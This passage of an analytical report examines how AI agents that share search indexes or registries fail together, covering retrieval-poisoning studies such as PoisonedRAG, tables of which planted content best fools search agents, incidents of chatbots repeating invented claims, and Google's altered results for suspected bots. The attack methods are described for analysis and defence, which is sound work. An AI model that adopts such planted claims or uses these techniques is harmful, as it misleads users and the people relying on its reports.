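None of these studies measures correlation caused by a shared source. Manrique and colleagues gave their models no internet access or tools, and Kim and colleagues used tests of what models already knew. But deployed agents often fail at retrieval. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) attributed 71.5% of the chatbots' errors to finding no adequate source or finding the wrong one, and only 3.3% to misreading the right one.

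Adding retrieval could raise or lower the correlation. Several of the hardest Colombian questions concerned a resolution that the models had not been given or a court ruling issued after their training. An accurate shared database could have corrected many of the 15 models at once, but a false entry in it could have misled them all.

Isolating the effect of the source requires keeping the model fixed and varying how many sources the agents read. Bara's experiment comes closest. It used one small language model throughout, which read invented memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies. The model had to calculate the total from three figures in each memo. The true revenues averaged 500, and the total implied by each memo differed from the truth by a random error with a standard deviation of 50.

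Averaging 32 readings of a single memo reduced the variance of the error only from 9,177 to 7,510. The 32 readings were therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones, and the typical error was still about 87. When Bara combined 16 readings of 16 different memos, the typical error was 23. The model was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from using more sources.

Bara's estimates also show why the readings of one memo agreed. About 33% of the variance in a reading's error came from the memo's own inaccuracy. Another 48% came from mistakes in reading or arithmetic that the model tended to repeat each time it read the memo. The remaining 19% varied independently and could average out. A stronger model would probably make fewer of the repeated mistakes. Agents that copy a package name do no arithmetic, so the source would probably account for most of the correlation between their errors.

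Bara's experiment supports the idea that a shared source links errors. Because the memos were inaccurate by accident, it does not estimate s, the share of agents that would accept a deliberate falsehood. No published experiment seems to have measured joint failure in a population of agents while varying how many read a compromised source.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) used the reverse design, keeping the evidence fixed and varying the models. A checking model from another family was expected to share fewer errors with the main judge, but it did not. A Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. Across six arrangements of models, error consistency with the large Qwen judge ranged from 0.34 to 0.65. The arrangement with the least similar errors improved accuracy by 10 points when it replaced the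 judge, and the one with the most similar errors improved it by 3. Because every arrangement used the same evidence, the study can't show how much of the remaining similarity came from the evidence.

### The case for a common source

A shared source may still be the best choice. A large registry can afford security staff and frequent corrections, while a thousand small ones would probably have more errors in total. Suppose each agent used its own source, and each source was independently compromised on 3% of days instead of 1%. Each agent would then err 2.8% of the time. Over 100 days, the separate sources would cause about 2,780 failures and the shared source about 1,590.

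Each owner also has a reason to choose the common source. It lowers the risk for a company with one agent from 2.8% to 1.6%, and that risk is the same whether the other 999 agents fail on the same day or on different days. If all the owners make this sensible choice, together they can cause the day with 604 failures.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, ask whether a more accurate shared source always improves even the average outcome. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm either ranks the candidates itself or uses an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

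If both firms use the algorithm, the one that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own ranking, that firm would usually get its first choice, and might find a good candidate whom the algorithm had underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions on the errors in the rankings, each firm can do better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two firms end up with worse employees on average than if both had made their own rankings. This can happen without an attack or a sudden change.

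The loss is small in their worked examples. It is about 4% in one with three candidates, and in another with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under a different assumption about ranking errors, sharing the algorithm has no effect. If the algorithm is accurate enough, the loss disappears because both firms hire the best people. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and found no grave risk to overall welfare in that market.

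Kleinberg and Raghavan's argument also depends on competition for something scarce, such as a job candidate whom only one firm can hire. It therefore matters for agents that choose job candidates or suppliers with limited stock. Agents that look up facts don't compete in this way, since a thousand projects can all install the same correct package. For them, a better-maintained shared source does reduce average error.

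Kim and colleagues tested the hiring case with real résumés and language models. Among simulated markets where firms used language models, hiring was worst when every firm used the same randomly chosen model. It was best when firms used the newest models from different companies. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. But rejections were still correlated across firms. When 20 firms used different models and each interviewed its top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job.

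### When the worst day matters more than the average

The average number of failures is enough to judge a common source when each failure does the same harm, no matter how many others happen that day. If a thousand agents write reports for different clients and each error takes an hour to correct, the common source saves about 12 hours a day on average, because the time it saves on ordinary days exceeds the extra time lost on bad ones.

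That changes if a limited backup has to deal with all the failures. Suppose a repair team can fix a fixed number of failures each day and the rest cause lasting harm:

| | Common source, compromised on 1% of days | Separate sources, each compromised on 3% of days |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failures per day | 16 | 28 |
| Failures on a very bad day | 604 | about 40 |
| Mean left unrepaired if the team can fix 20 a day | 5.8 | 8.0 |
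| Mean left unrepaired if the team can fix 50 a day | 5.5 | practically 0 |
| Mean of the squared number of failures | 3,759 | 801 |

With a team that can fix 20 failures a day, the common source is still better. A team that can fix 50 would handle almost every failure from the separate sources, but the extra capacity would hardly help with the common source. On that source's bad day, the team would still leave 554 failures unrepaired. A team large enough for the average number of failures can therefore fall far short on the day the agents fail together.

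The worst day also matters most when losses grow faster than the number of failures, as they can when many agents sell the same asset at once. If the loss grows with the square of the number of failures, the common source causes 4.7 times the loss that the separate sources do, even though it causes fewer failures overall.

Losses can also grow more slowly than the number of failures. If one installation of the wrong package exposes a password that opens all thousand projects, the other 999 installations add little harm. It could then be better for the failures to happen together on fewer days, because more days would pass without any exposure, provided that agents seldom make that mistake independently.

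## False content placed in a shared source

In the model of the thousand coding agents, s was the share of agents that accept a falsehood when their source contains one. An agent accepts a planted falsehood if its search software retrieves the false document and its language model adopts the claim, by repeating it or acting on it. If 60% of the agents retrieve a planted page and a quarter of those adopt its claim, s is 0.15.

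### The two conditions a planted document must meet

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The paper studies retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a question using the database texts closest to it in meaning.

The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question is easy to retrieve but contains no answer, while a convincing false passage may not resemble the question closely enough to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues therefore joined the target question, word for word, to a passage of about 30 words that GPT-4 wrote to support the false answer. An attacker can use the question this way without knowing anything about the search software. For the question of who runs OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote that Tim Cook of Apple had joined as chief executive. They tested each passage by giving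 it to a model on its own, and had GPT-4 write another if the model did not produce the false answer. Each passage took one to three calls to GPT-4 on average.

They planted five such texts for each of 100 questions in each of three databases, which held 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts. Google's PaLM 2 then gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. Without the planted texts, it answered 70% to 83% correctly. Texts that contained only the question were always retrieved from the smallest database, but the model gave the false answer 3% of the time. Texts that contained only the false passage made up about half of what the software retrieved from that database, and 69% of the answers were false.

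The set-up favoured the attacker because the software passed the five closest texts to the model and the attacker had planted five, so the model read almost nothing else. The success rate fell when the software retrieved more texts than the attacker had planted. It was also lower, at 72%, 58% and 52%, for an agent that could search the database several times with its own queries. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested an attack called CorruptRAG, which plants only one text per question, and still reported better results than earlier attacks.

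*TRIS* (2026) distinguishes poisoning at retrieval from the older kind, which corrupts the data that developers use to train a model. Only poisoning at retrieval works through a shared source. It requires only a way to put a text into the collection. It can affect existing models as soon as they retrieve the text, and it stops once the text is gone from the index and from any stored copies. Poisoned training data affects only models trained afterwards, but deleting the original page does not remove its effect from those models. News reports often confuse the two. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a false page that chatbots repeated within 24 hours, which is far too soon for training to be a likely explanation.

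### Newer models and search agents

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 recent models as web search agents. The agents answered 44 questions that called for a recommendation in health, finance, law or consumer technology. A program intercepted Google's ten results and replaced one or three of them with planted pages that promoted a particular product or service. The experiment therefore measured how often the models adopted the planted claim once it was in their search results.

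The attacks succeeded 13.4% of the time on average. The rate was 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. It also depended heavily on what the attacker planted:

| Planted content | Results replaced | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text that instructs the agent | 1 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden text that states a false fact | 1 | 2.4% | 18.2% |
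| False summary in the result list, with a neutral page behind it | 1 | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Page that imitates an institution | 1 | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem independent and agree | 3 | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three pages, with the later ones citing the earlier | 3 | 37.2% | 75.0% |

The choice of model made little difference in 2024, when the version of PoisonedRAG that copied the question succeeded at least 88% of the time on all eight models, but it made a large difference in 2026. Some of the fall in success rates must come from the different set-up, since Chen and colleagues left at least seven genuine results in the list.

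Planted instructions have lost more of their effectiveness than planted false facts. In tests by Zou and colleagues, planted texts that told the model what to answer worked 62% to 93% of the time, compared with an average of 0.3% for the hidden instructions in 2026. Developers have had years to train models to ignore commands in retrieved text, but that training does little against false facts. Planted instructions are harder to defend against in registries, because an agent loads a skill in order to follow it.

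Chen and colleagues also found that the attack succeeded more often when more distinct sources supported the claim. Repeating one source did not help the attacker, and neither did a higher position in the list. Counting distinct sources is a reasonable way to weigh evidence if different people wrote them. Three pages from one attacker are no better evidence than one, but an agent that sees three names and three web addresses has little sign that they share an author.

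If the thousand agents were split equally among these 13 models and all retrieved the three pages with the chain of citations, an average of about 372 would adopt the false recommendation over many questions. About 58 of the 77 agents on Gemini 3.5 Flash would adopt it, and none of the 77 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a single question, the total could be far higher or lower, because agents with the same model and search results would probably give similar answers. If all thousand ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a majority vote might endorse the attacker's product on about three questions in four.

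A model that resists one kind of false claim can accept another. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues planted pages recommending made-up agent skills, so that endorsing a skill meant giving a command to install it. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted the skills in 17 of 18 cases when several apparently independent pages supported them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite error, rejecting OpenClaw, a real agent framework, in eight of ten cases with no planted content.

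*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 34 studies of agents that read many web pages and write a report with citations. In one of these studies, Zhang and others rewrote about 13 words on a single page of user-written content that already ranked well. Agents retrieved the page in 57% to 76% of their research runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of their reports. A citation doesn't prove that the report adopted the planted claim.

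Multiplying these retrieval rates by Chen and colleagues' average of 13.4% gives an s of about 0.08 to 0.10, well below the level at which a majority vote fails. Multiplying the highest rates in the two studies gives 0.57, which is enough to make the vote fail, but this assumes that agents would retrieve all three planted pages as often as they retrieved Zhang's single page. These estimates are rough at best because the studies used different models and tasks.

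Luo and colleagues ran their own experiment in which the attacker invented a criterion for comparing products instead of praising one directly. An agent that reads about the criterion may then search for it and use it in its report. Over 3,520 runs in an offline copy of the web, this made the attacker's product the top choice in 16% to 28% of reports. Planted instructions and ordinary promotional pages had almost no effect for the same budget. None of the 34 studies followed a planted page through a commercial AI product from publication to the final answer. The evidence on these products comes mostly from journalists and pranksters.

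### The cost of misleading one more agent

An attacker who plants a document pays for it once, however many agents later read it. If the document costs F, N agents look up the question, and a share s of them adopt the claim, then

```
cost per misled agent = F / (N × s)
```

If a planted page costs $300 and misleads 15% of the agents that ask the question it targets, the attacker pays an average of $200 per misled agent when ten agents ask, $2 when a thousand ask, and 2 cents when a hundred thousand ask. Approaching each agent separately, at $1 an attempt with one attempt in four succeeding, would cost $4 per misled agent regardless of the number of agents. In this example, the shared page is cheaper once more than 500 agents ask the question.

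Most of the cost of F is in placing it, because writing it costs almost nothing. Zou and colleagues needed only a few calls to GPT-4 for each text, but they assumed that the attacker could get it into the database. They cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. On the open web, an industry now sells placement through generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of shaping web content so that AI systems retrieve and recommend it. Much of GEO is ordinary marketing. According to City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI*, numerous companies in China specialise in publishing articles in bulk so that AI models will cite them.

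The attacker has to write new texts for each question. Targeting 100 questions with five texts each takes 500 texts, and a text about one library's installation command doesn't affect an agent that asks about another library. Attackers therefore have more reason to target popular questions, or pages that agents retrieve for many different questions. OECD's *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of incidents, describes a case involving such a page. Somebody vandalised Sam Altman's Wikipedia page, and both Google's AI search and the information panel beside its results reported that he had died.

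When Wikipedia's editors restore a page, the correction also reaches every agent that reads the page afterwards. Someone who knows that a claim is false is more likely to see and report it if it has a large audience, so an attacker who wants the claim to last may prefer to target questions that only agents ask.

### What limits the reach

Wording their queries differently gives agents only limited protection from planted texts. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each target question in five ways and left the planted texts unchanged. The attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87%, from 99% to 93%, and from 91% to 79%. The search software compares meanings, and a rephrased question keeps most of its meaning. Agents that break a task into different steps may search for different things and never retrieve the planted texts.

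Search results also vary with the user's country, language and account, and with the supplier behind the assistant. Chen and colleagues took all their results from Google in English for the United States, so their figures omit this variation. The variation could reduce the number of agents that see a planted page on any one day, but it would also make the page harder to find for someone trying to reproduce a wrong answer.

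Competing documents are probably a stronger protection. A false claim about a well-known subject has to outrank long-established pages in the search results, and the model then reads it alongside pages that contradict it. A false claim about something nobody has written about has no competition. New products, local businesses and obscure software packages are therefore more exposed than famous ones, and agents look up many obscure packages.

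Models can also discount weak evidence, and some do this well. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots did better than expected, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. Google's summaries debunked false narratives most of the time, Microsoft Bing's mostly failed to, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Propaganda is a comparatively easy test because fact-checkers have usually published rebuttals that a model can retrieve, while a newly invented falsehood has no published rebuttals.

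### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a championship in South Dakota that does not exist. Schneier quotes him as saying that within 24 hours the Gemini app, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Claude was not. The chatbots sometimes noted that the page might be a joke. After Germain added a line saying that it was not satire, they seemed to take it more seriously for a while.

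Germain had chosen a question with no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's record of searches for the topic is a flat line, so a single page could dominate it. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain said that Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published a rival page naming herself champion, but the chatbot she was trying to influence still named him. He thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and several blog posts had by then repeated his claim, even though the BBC article said it was false.

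Two of the three products that repeated the claim belong to Google and presumably use the same index, so their agreement is weak evidence that the claim spread widely. ChatGPT's answer is harder to explain because ChatGPT draws on both OpenAI's own index and copies of Google's results, and Germain did not report which of them supplied his page. Either a common index or separate crawls could therefore account for it. It is also unclear why Claude did not repeat the claim. Gizmodo suggests that it was either more discerning or slower to pick up the page. Chen and colleagues' results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 make the first explanation plausible, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in 12.5% of their cases, so its plausibility depends heavily on which Claude model answered.

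When Gizmodo checked later, Google's summary no longer named any journalist. ChatGPT first listed hypothetical champions and then, when pressed, said Germain's title came from a single misleading or humorous source. These changes did not necessarily fix the underlying weakness. Germain had also made up a ranking of traffic police officers who are good with hula hoops, and when a Scientific American journalist searched for it while interviewing him, Google's summary repeated the invented officers' names.

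### The wristband that did not exist

On 15 March 2026, China Central Television's annual consumer-rights programme showed an industry insider making up a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, whose features included "quantum-entanglement sensors". He used a program called the Liqing GEO Optimisation System, which is sold openly on a Chinese e-commerce platform, according to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026). The program generated articles about the wristband and published them online.

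According to *AI也会「以讹传讹」？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, one chatbot could describe the wristband two hours later and cited an article from the same day. The insider then published fake expert tests, industry rankings and customer reviews. When he next asked for a health wristband recommendation, two chatbots placed the Apollo-9 near the top. This order of events fits the experiments. Only the planted article could answer a question about the Apollo-9, but a request for a recommendation brought in real products, and by then several apparently different sources supported the claim. However, the broadcast had no comparison group, so the second result might have come from the passage of time as much as from the extra articles. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) says that people in China call such abuse "poisoning" and describes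 it as flooding the internet with false information to manufacture consensus.

Accounts of the broadcast differ on the timing and the number of systems. China Daily reports that two mainstream models recommended the wristband within hours after more than a dozen articles were uploaded. China Media Project reports that one popular chatbot did so within hours and multiple platforms did three days later. The reports do not mention any chatbots that rejected the claim. The programme did not name the chatbots, as TechRepublic's *China Probe* notes, so outsiders cannot tell whether they shared an index. Two separate crawlers could also have collected different articles and led to the same recommendation.

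A chatbot also seems to have recommended the wristband to ordinary users. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reported on 19 March that the chatbot, which it did not name, had been doing so over the previous week.

### The president and the rabies story

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes a summary above the search results, falsely stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group whose members make up stories for AI systems to pick up. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) quotes one of the group's posts, which claimed that Trump caught the disease from Vice President JD Vance and that Vance had died two days earlier at the age of 205.

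The vice president's age would probably have made a person doubt the story. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* traces the claim from the group to WKNA49 News, a site that reported the death as real. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), Search Assist cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report. Its summary did not cite Reddit. The joke therefore seemed to come from a news site and to be confirmed by a national broadcaster, although the group was its only origin.

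The wording of the search may also have helped the false article surface. A screenshot of the answer shows the query "when did trump die of rabies", which assumes the death and matches the false article more closely than the thousands of pages about a living president. AdNews says the summary also appeared when people asked whether Trump was dead. If so, it drew on the false article over genuine news even when the wording did not favour that article.

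OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), another AI-generated summary, attributes the false story to poisoned training data. Retrieval is the better explanation, because the AI's answer cited web pages about an event dated only weeks earlier.

The reports name no other assistant that repeated the story, but they also do not describe anyone testing other assistants. One product's answer is not enough to determine whether the claim would have spread through a common index or separate crawls. DuckDuckGo said that somebody had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, and it fixed the result. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because the content was clearly satire, so other companies' crawlers could still collect the group's posts.

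## Rankings and results changed without notice

The rabies story reached DuckDuckGo's users because somebody had written a false article. But agents can also go wrong when every document in an index is true, because an agent that reads only the first few results depends on whoever ranks the results.

### Ten true documents

Suppose each of the thousand coding agents has to decide whether its project should move from version 3 of a library to version 4. The index holds ten reports, A to J, from developers who tried it. Five say that the upgrade worked (+) and five that it broke something (-), and all ten are honest. Each agent reads the first five reports and follows the majority. Then the index's operator swaps E and F:

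```
position    1    2    3    4    5  |  6    7    8    9    10
before      A+   B-   C+   D-   E+ |  F-   G+   H-   I+   J-
after       A+   B-   C+   D-   F- |  E+   G+   H-   I+   J-
```

Before the swap, three of the five reports favour the upgrade, and afterwards three oppose it. The agents reverse their decision although nobody has added, edited or deleted a document, and the full set of ten reports remains evenly split. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten reports, and exactly half of them give a majority for upgrading, so the operator can produce either answer by choosing the order.

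A swap changes what an agent reads only if the agent's cut falls between the two positions. An agent that reads three results, or eight, has the same reports as before. In general, swapping positions i and j, where i is the higher on the page, affects an agent that reads the first k results if

```
i ≤ k < j
```

If the thousand agents were spread evenly between reading only the first result and reading all ten, swapping E and F, the fifth and sixth results, would affect about a hundred of them, those that read exactly five. If all thousand read five because that is the search tool's default, the swap would affect all of them. Swapping A and J, the first and tenth results, would affect every agent that reads fewer than ten.

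Agents may also give more weight to an early result than to a later one, even when they read both. In Chen and colleagues' study, a higher position did not help the planted pages, but the models received all ten results, so the study did not test the effect of showing an agent only the top results. The finding also may not apply to shopping agents, because an agent has less to compare between two similar products than between two articles.

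Some agents in effect apply a cut twice, as ChatGPT does when it opens only a few of the pages it retrieves.

### Google's results in autumn 2026

In September 2026, companies that automatically collect Google's results began to receive pages that looked complete but lacked most of the usual sites. The most detailed account is *Poisoned Google SERPs* (search engine results pages), a study by Nozzle. Nozzle sells businesses data on where their sites appear in search results, and it has stored every results page it has collected since 2020. Nozzle calls the changed pages "poisoned", but "altered" is clearer because the study doesn't suggest that anyone had planted false content in Google's index.

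Kazlauskas (2026), in *Poisoned SERPs*, describes how Nozzle identified altered search results pages. Nozzle used 20 August to 9 September as its baseline and judged only search phrases with five or more baseline readings. A site counted as usual for a phrase if it appeared in the top ten on at least 60% of the baseline pages. A page counted as altered if fewer than half of the usual sites appeared on it and the usual sites came back on a later check. The second condition was meant to exclude lasting changes in Google's ranking.

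Nozzle collected 27.5 million pages from 49 countries between 13 September and 9 October, and had enough history to judge 17.8 million of them. It classed 8.0% as altered, compared with 0.17% in the baseline period. Google began refusing large numbers of Nozzle's requests on 13 September, and the first altered pages arrived a week later. They made up about a quarter of all pages from 27 to 29 September, and between 5% and 11% a day from the start of October. When Nozzle repeated a search under normal conditions, the new page contained 88.5% of the sites on the previous one, compared with 20.7% for an altered page, according to Search Engine Journal.

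Nozzle later extended the study to 21 October and dropped the condition that the usual sites had to return. Search Engine Journal reported that 8.7% of first pages were altered on this looser test. The test can count a genuine change in ranking as an altered page, but the figure hardly moved, so such changes probably account for little of it.

The rate in Nozzle's searches varied by country and topic. DonanımHaber's *Google arama sonuçlarını kasıtlı olarak zehirliyor*, a Turkish news article, gives 8.5% for the United States and 3% for the United Kingdom. For American searches on legal topics, the rate was 15.9% over the whole period and 51.3% on 27 September. If Google treated an agent's requests like Nozzle's, an agent researching law firms would therefore have been more exposed than most.

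The share of altered pages also depended on how a request reached Google. In early October, 1% to 7% of the pages from one of Nozzle's collection routes were altered each day, compared with 9% to 30% from another route on the same days. Two scraping services that copy the same index can therefore return different results for the same question. An assistant that used both might notice the difference, even though neither service has its own index.

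Forums and social networks filled much of the gap. Reddit appeared in the top ten on 28.8% of altered pages, up from 20.8% normally, and Facebook, LinkedIn, Instagram and Quora also gained. Search Engine Journal's *Rank Tracker Data, ChatGPT Tags & AI Search Links* reports that the sites Nozzle's customers were tracking, which would normally rank in the top ten, were missing from it on 58.6% of altered pages, compared with 2.7% in the baseline.

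The altered page still answered the query and was not necessarily false. A Reddit thread about a software fault may be more useful than the manufacturer's page. But anyone can post on Reddit, and r/poisonai's members post there to mislead AI systems. A ranking that favours forums makes such posts more likely to reach an agent.

### Results about one word of the query

A second fault appeared in the same weeks. Search Engine Journal's *Rank Trackers Find Google Results About One Word Of A Query* reports that another rank-tracking company, SE Ranking, analysed 10,000 search phrases in the United States. For "business bank line of credit", the first nine results came from banks and lenders. Music videos, the messaging app LINE and a hotel called The Line appeared further down.

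On 16 September, SE Ranking estimated that 0.09% of its phrases had any unrelated results. A day later the estimate was 57.3%, and by 24 September it was 67.2%. These percentages are much higher than Nozzle's because SE Ranking saved up to 50 results for each phrase and counted the phrase if any of them were unrelated.

The unrelated results never began in the top five, and in 96.5% of the affected lists they began at position nine or lower. An agent that read only five results would not have seen them, while one that read twenty would have taken in a lot of irrelevant text. Nozzle found a similar pattern in the desktop searches it could judge. The second page of results did not match part of the query in 12.6% of those searches, compared with 2.2% for the first page.

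A language model would probably notice that a hotel has nothing to do with a bank loan. The pages in Nozzle's main study are harder to recognise because they stay on the subject.

### How far the estimates agree

Several of Nozzle's competitors published figures of their own, which Search Engine Journal collected:

| Company | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nozzle | First pages with fewer than half of the usual sites, 13 September to 21 October | 8.7% |
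| SEOmonitor | Results that were incomplete or incorrect, as a daily average over an unstated period | About 8% |
| Ahrefs | Search results affected "over the past few weeks", depending on the data provider | 5% to 20% |
| AccuRanker | Stored desktop first pages that differed from both the day before and the day after | 30.2% on 25 September, 0.58% on 17 October |

The match between Nozzle and SEOmonitor is partly luck. SEOmonitor's figure includes incomplete pages, and Ahrefs doesn't say whether it counted before or after its own filters removed the worst results. AccuRanker's low figure for October may reflect better filtering by AccuRanker as much as a change at Google. Still, four competing companies all reported the problem, so a fault in Nozzle's own software is unlikely to explain it.

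All four sell data they collect from Google, or reports based on it, so they have a reason to blame Google for errors their customers notice. Kazlauskas was writing for Decodo, which sells scraping services. No outsider has audited their checks. Nozzle also compared each page with the history of the same search phrase, not with what a person saw in a browser at the same moment. Its figures are therefore good evidence that automated requests received unusual pages, but weaker evidence that only automated requests did.

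### What Google may have intended

Nozzle attributes the altered pages to Google's efforts to stop AI companies from collecting its results in bulk, and says rank trackers were caught by accident. Search Engine Roundtable's *Third-Party Google Rank Tracking Not Fully Working Now* (2026) also names AI bots and SerpApi, which Google is suing, as the likely targets. It quotes Derek Perkins of Nozzle as saying that Google is blocking large ranges of internet addresses, showing more CAPTCHAs (tests meant to tell people from software) and putting bad data into the results it returns for suspicious requests.

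Google has not confirmed this. It had made no statement about the altered pages by 22 October, and Search Engine Journal later reported that Google had said only that its technical measures were meant to curb abusive behaviour. The same article suggests that Google may want to stop competitors from distilling its rankings (training a model to imitate them). It notes that Google's security team has described degrading its AI models' output for people who try to copy them. The team's reports do not mention search results, so this explanation is speculation.

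The timing suggests that the change was deliberate. Altered pages followed a week of mass refusals, and SE Ranking's rate jumped from almost nothing to more than half overnight. But Google may have been giving suspected bots a cheaper page rather than trying to deceive anyone. Its AI-written summaries are expensive to generate, and they appeared on 34.9% of altered pages, compared with 54.2% normally. Search Engine Journal's *Google Is Fighting SERP Tracking. AI Agents May Make It Worse* makes a related argument about cost, citing the internet company Cloudflare, which found that daily requests from AI agents on its network grew by more than 1,700% in a year. Advertising and shopping results stayed fairly stable, which fits either explanation.

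A results page altered to save money affects the agent in the same way as one altered to mislead a competitor, because both lack the usual sites.

### From altered pages to altered answers

Altered pages reached at least one company that supplies AI products. On 14 October, SerpApi, whose customers include Perplexity, announced a software change meant to let fewer of these pages through, according to Search Engine Journal. A day earlier, a comment in the same discussion had relayed a customer's request for a warning when a search returned nothing relevant, because services that use the data had to review every response themselves.

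The rank-tracking companies counted altered pages, though, and did not measure whether any assistant's answers changed. The pages could have changed much more than the answers, because an assistant might reach the same answer from a Reddit thread as from the usual site, or might have used another index for that question.

A tracking fault can look like a change in rankings. In October, visits labelled as coming from ChatGPT dropped by about 45% on websites tracked by the company Graphite. Analysts traced the drop to links that had lost their tracking tag after GPT-6 rolled out, so people were probably still clicking on them. Cedric Huesler of Adobe said that OpenAI had confirmed a bug to him, and that labelled visits had returned almost to normal across thousands of websites by 15 October.

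### Why a refusal is safer than a plausible page

A search engine can respond to a suspected bot by refusing the request, requiring a CAPTCHA or returning an altered page. The first two normally cause an error that software can detect, but an altered page arrives with status code 200, the code for a successful request.

An agent can recover more easily from a refused request than from an altered page. Suppose Google refuses 8% of requests at random. An agent that retries once gets no page 0.64% of the time, and one that retries twice gets none 0.05% of the time. If the retries fail, it can try another supplier or tell its user that the search failed. If Google alters 8% of pages, the agent accepts every altered page because nothing prompts it to retry. A second request would often have helped, since 80% of the alterations that Nozzle recorded lasted for only one reading. Rank trackers can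 find the rest by comparing a page with weeks of earlier ones, but an agent that starts each task afresh doesn't have those earlier pages.

The error can also outlast the page if the agent writes its conclusion into a report or a company wiki.

Refused requests can still cause many agents to fail at once. Search Engine Journal's *Check Your Nov. 18 Rank Data Before Blaming The Core Update* reported that on 18 November, Nozzle received only 11.6% of its usual volume of results over ten hours, and deliveries from all five of its suppliers fell. Some requests ended at a sign-in page, which software could not get past by solving a challenge or waiting. Agents that relied on those suppliers might have lost their search results at the same time. But their owners could have seen the errors the same day, and nobody would have acted on a wrong result.

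### The end of the 100-result page

Google had already changed what scrapers could collect a year earlier. Until September 2025, adding "num=100" to the address of a Google search returned a hundred results on one page. After Google disabled this option, collecting the same results took about ten requests. Practical Ecommerce's *Did Google Just Prevent Rank Tracking?* reported that Tim Soulo of Ahrefs had hinted that the company's tool would probably cover only the first two pages of results, to remain affordable.

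Google gave no official reason, but Search Engine Journal linked the change to a Google job advertisement for someone to measure the impact of scrapers and design defences against them.

The removal changed websites' statistics almost immediately. Bell (2025), in *Google's ?num=100 Elimination Just Inflated Everyone's SEO Metrics*, found that the average position Google reported for websites improved by between 9% (online retail) and 47% (companies that sell to other businesses). Bell calls this a data artefact. Suppose ten people see a site at position 5, and ten scrapers load a long results page that lists it at position 75. Its average position is 40. If the scrapers stop loading the long page, the average becomes 5, although the site has not moved.

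The same change could in principle have altered which sites AI assistants cite. If an assistant's supplier passed on a hundred results before the change and only twenty after it, the sites at positions 21 to 100 would have disappeared from the results the assistant could choose from, even though Google's ranking stayed the same.

The causal claim is plausible for assistants that read deep into the results, but it is unproven. A fall in a site's citations after September 2025 supports it only if the assistant was using copied Google results for those questions and its supplier was passing on results from below the new cut. The lost citations should also come mostly from sites that ranked below the cut, while sites in the top ten keep theirs. Bell's figures are about positions on Google, so they can't settle any of these points. An assistant that had only ever read the first ten results would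 have lost nothing, so a change in its citations would need another explanation, such as a new model or a different supplier.

### Four causes that look alike

An agent that receives an unfamiliar list of results cannot tell from the list why it changed. At least four causes are possible, and they reach different groups of agents:

| Cause | Whose results change | How long the change tends to last |
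|---|---|---|
| Attack on the ranking | Everyone who searches for the targeted terms | Until the search engine demotes the promoted pages |
| Ranking update | Everyone who uses the index | Until a later update |
| Degradation for suspected bots | Automated requests that the search engine distrusts | Often a single request |
| Personalisation | People who share a location, device or search history | As long as those stay the same |

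Attackers have manipulated rankings since long before language models. In the spring of 2011, a modest botnet of compromised websites could push pages up Google's results for thousands of search terms within 24 hours. Google now defines spam to include attempts to manipulate its AI-generated answers as well as its rankings. It says that offending sites may rank lower or disappear, so its response to an attack can also change the rankings.

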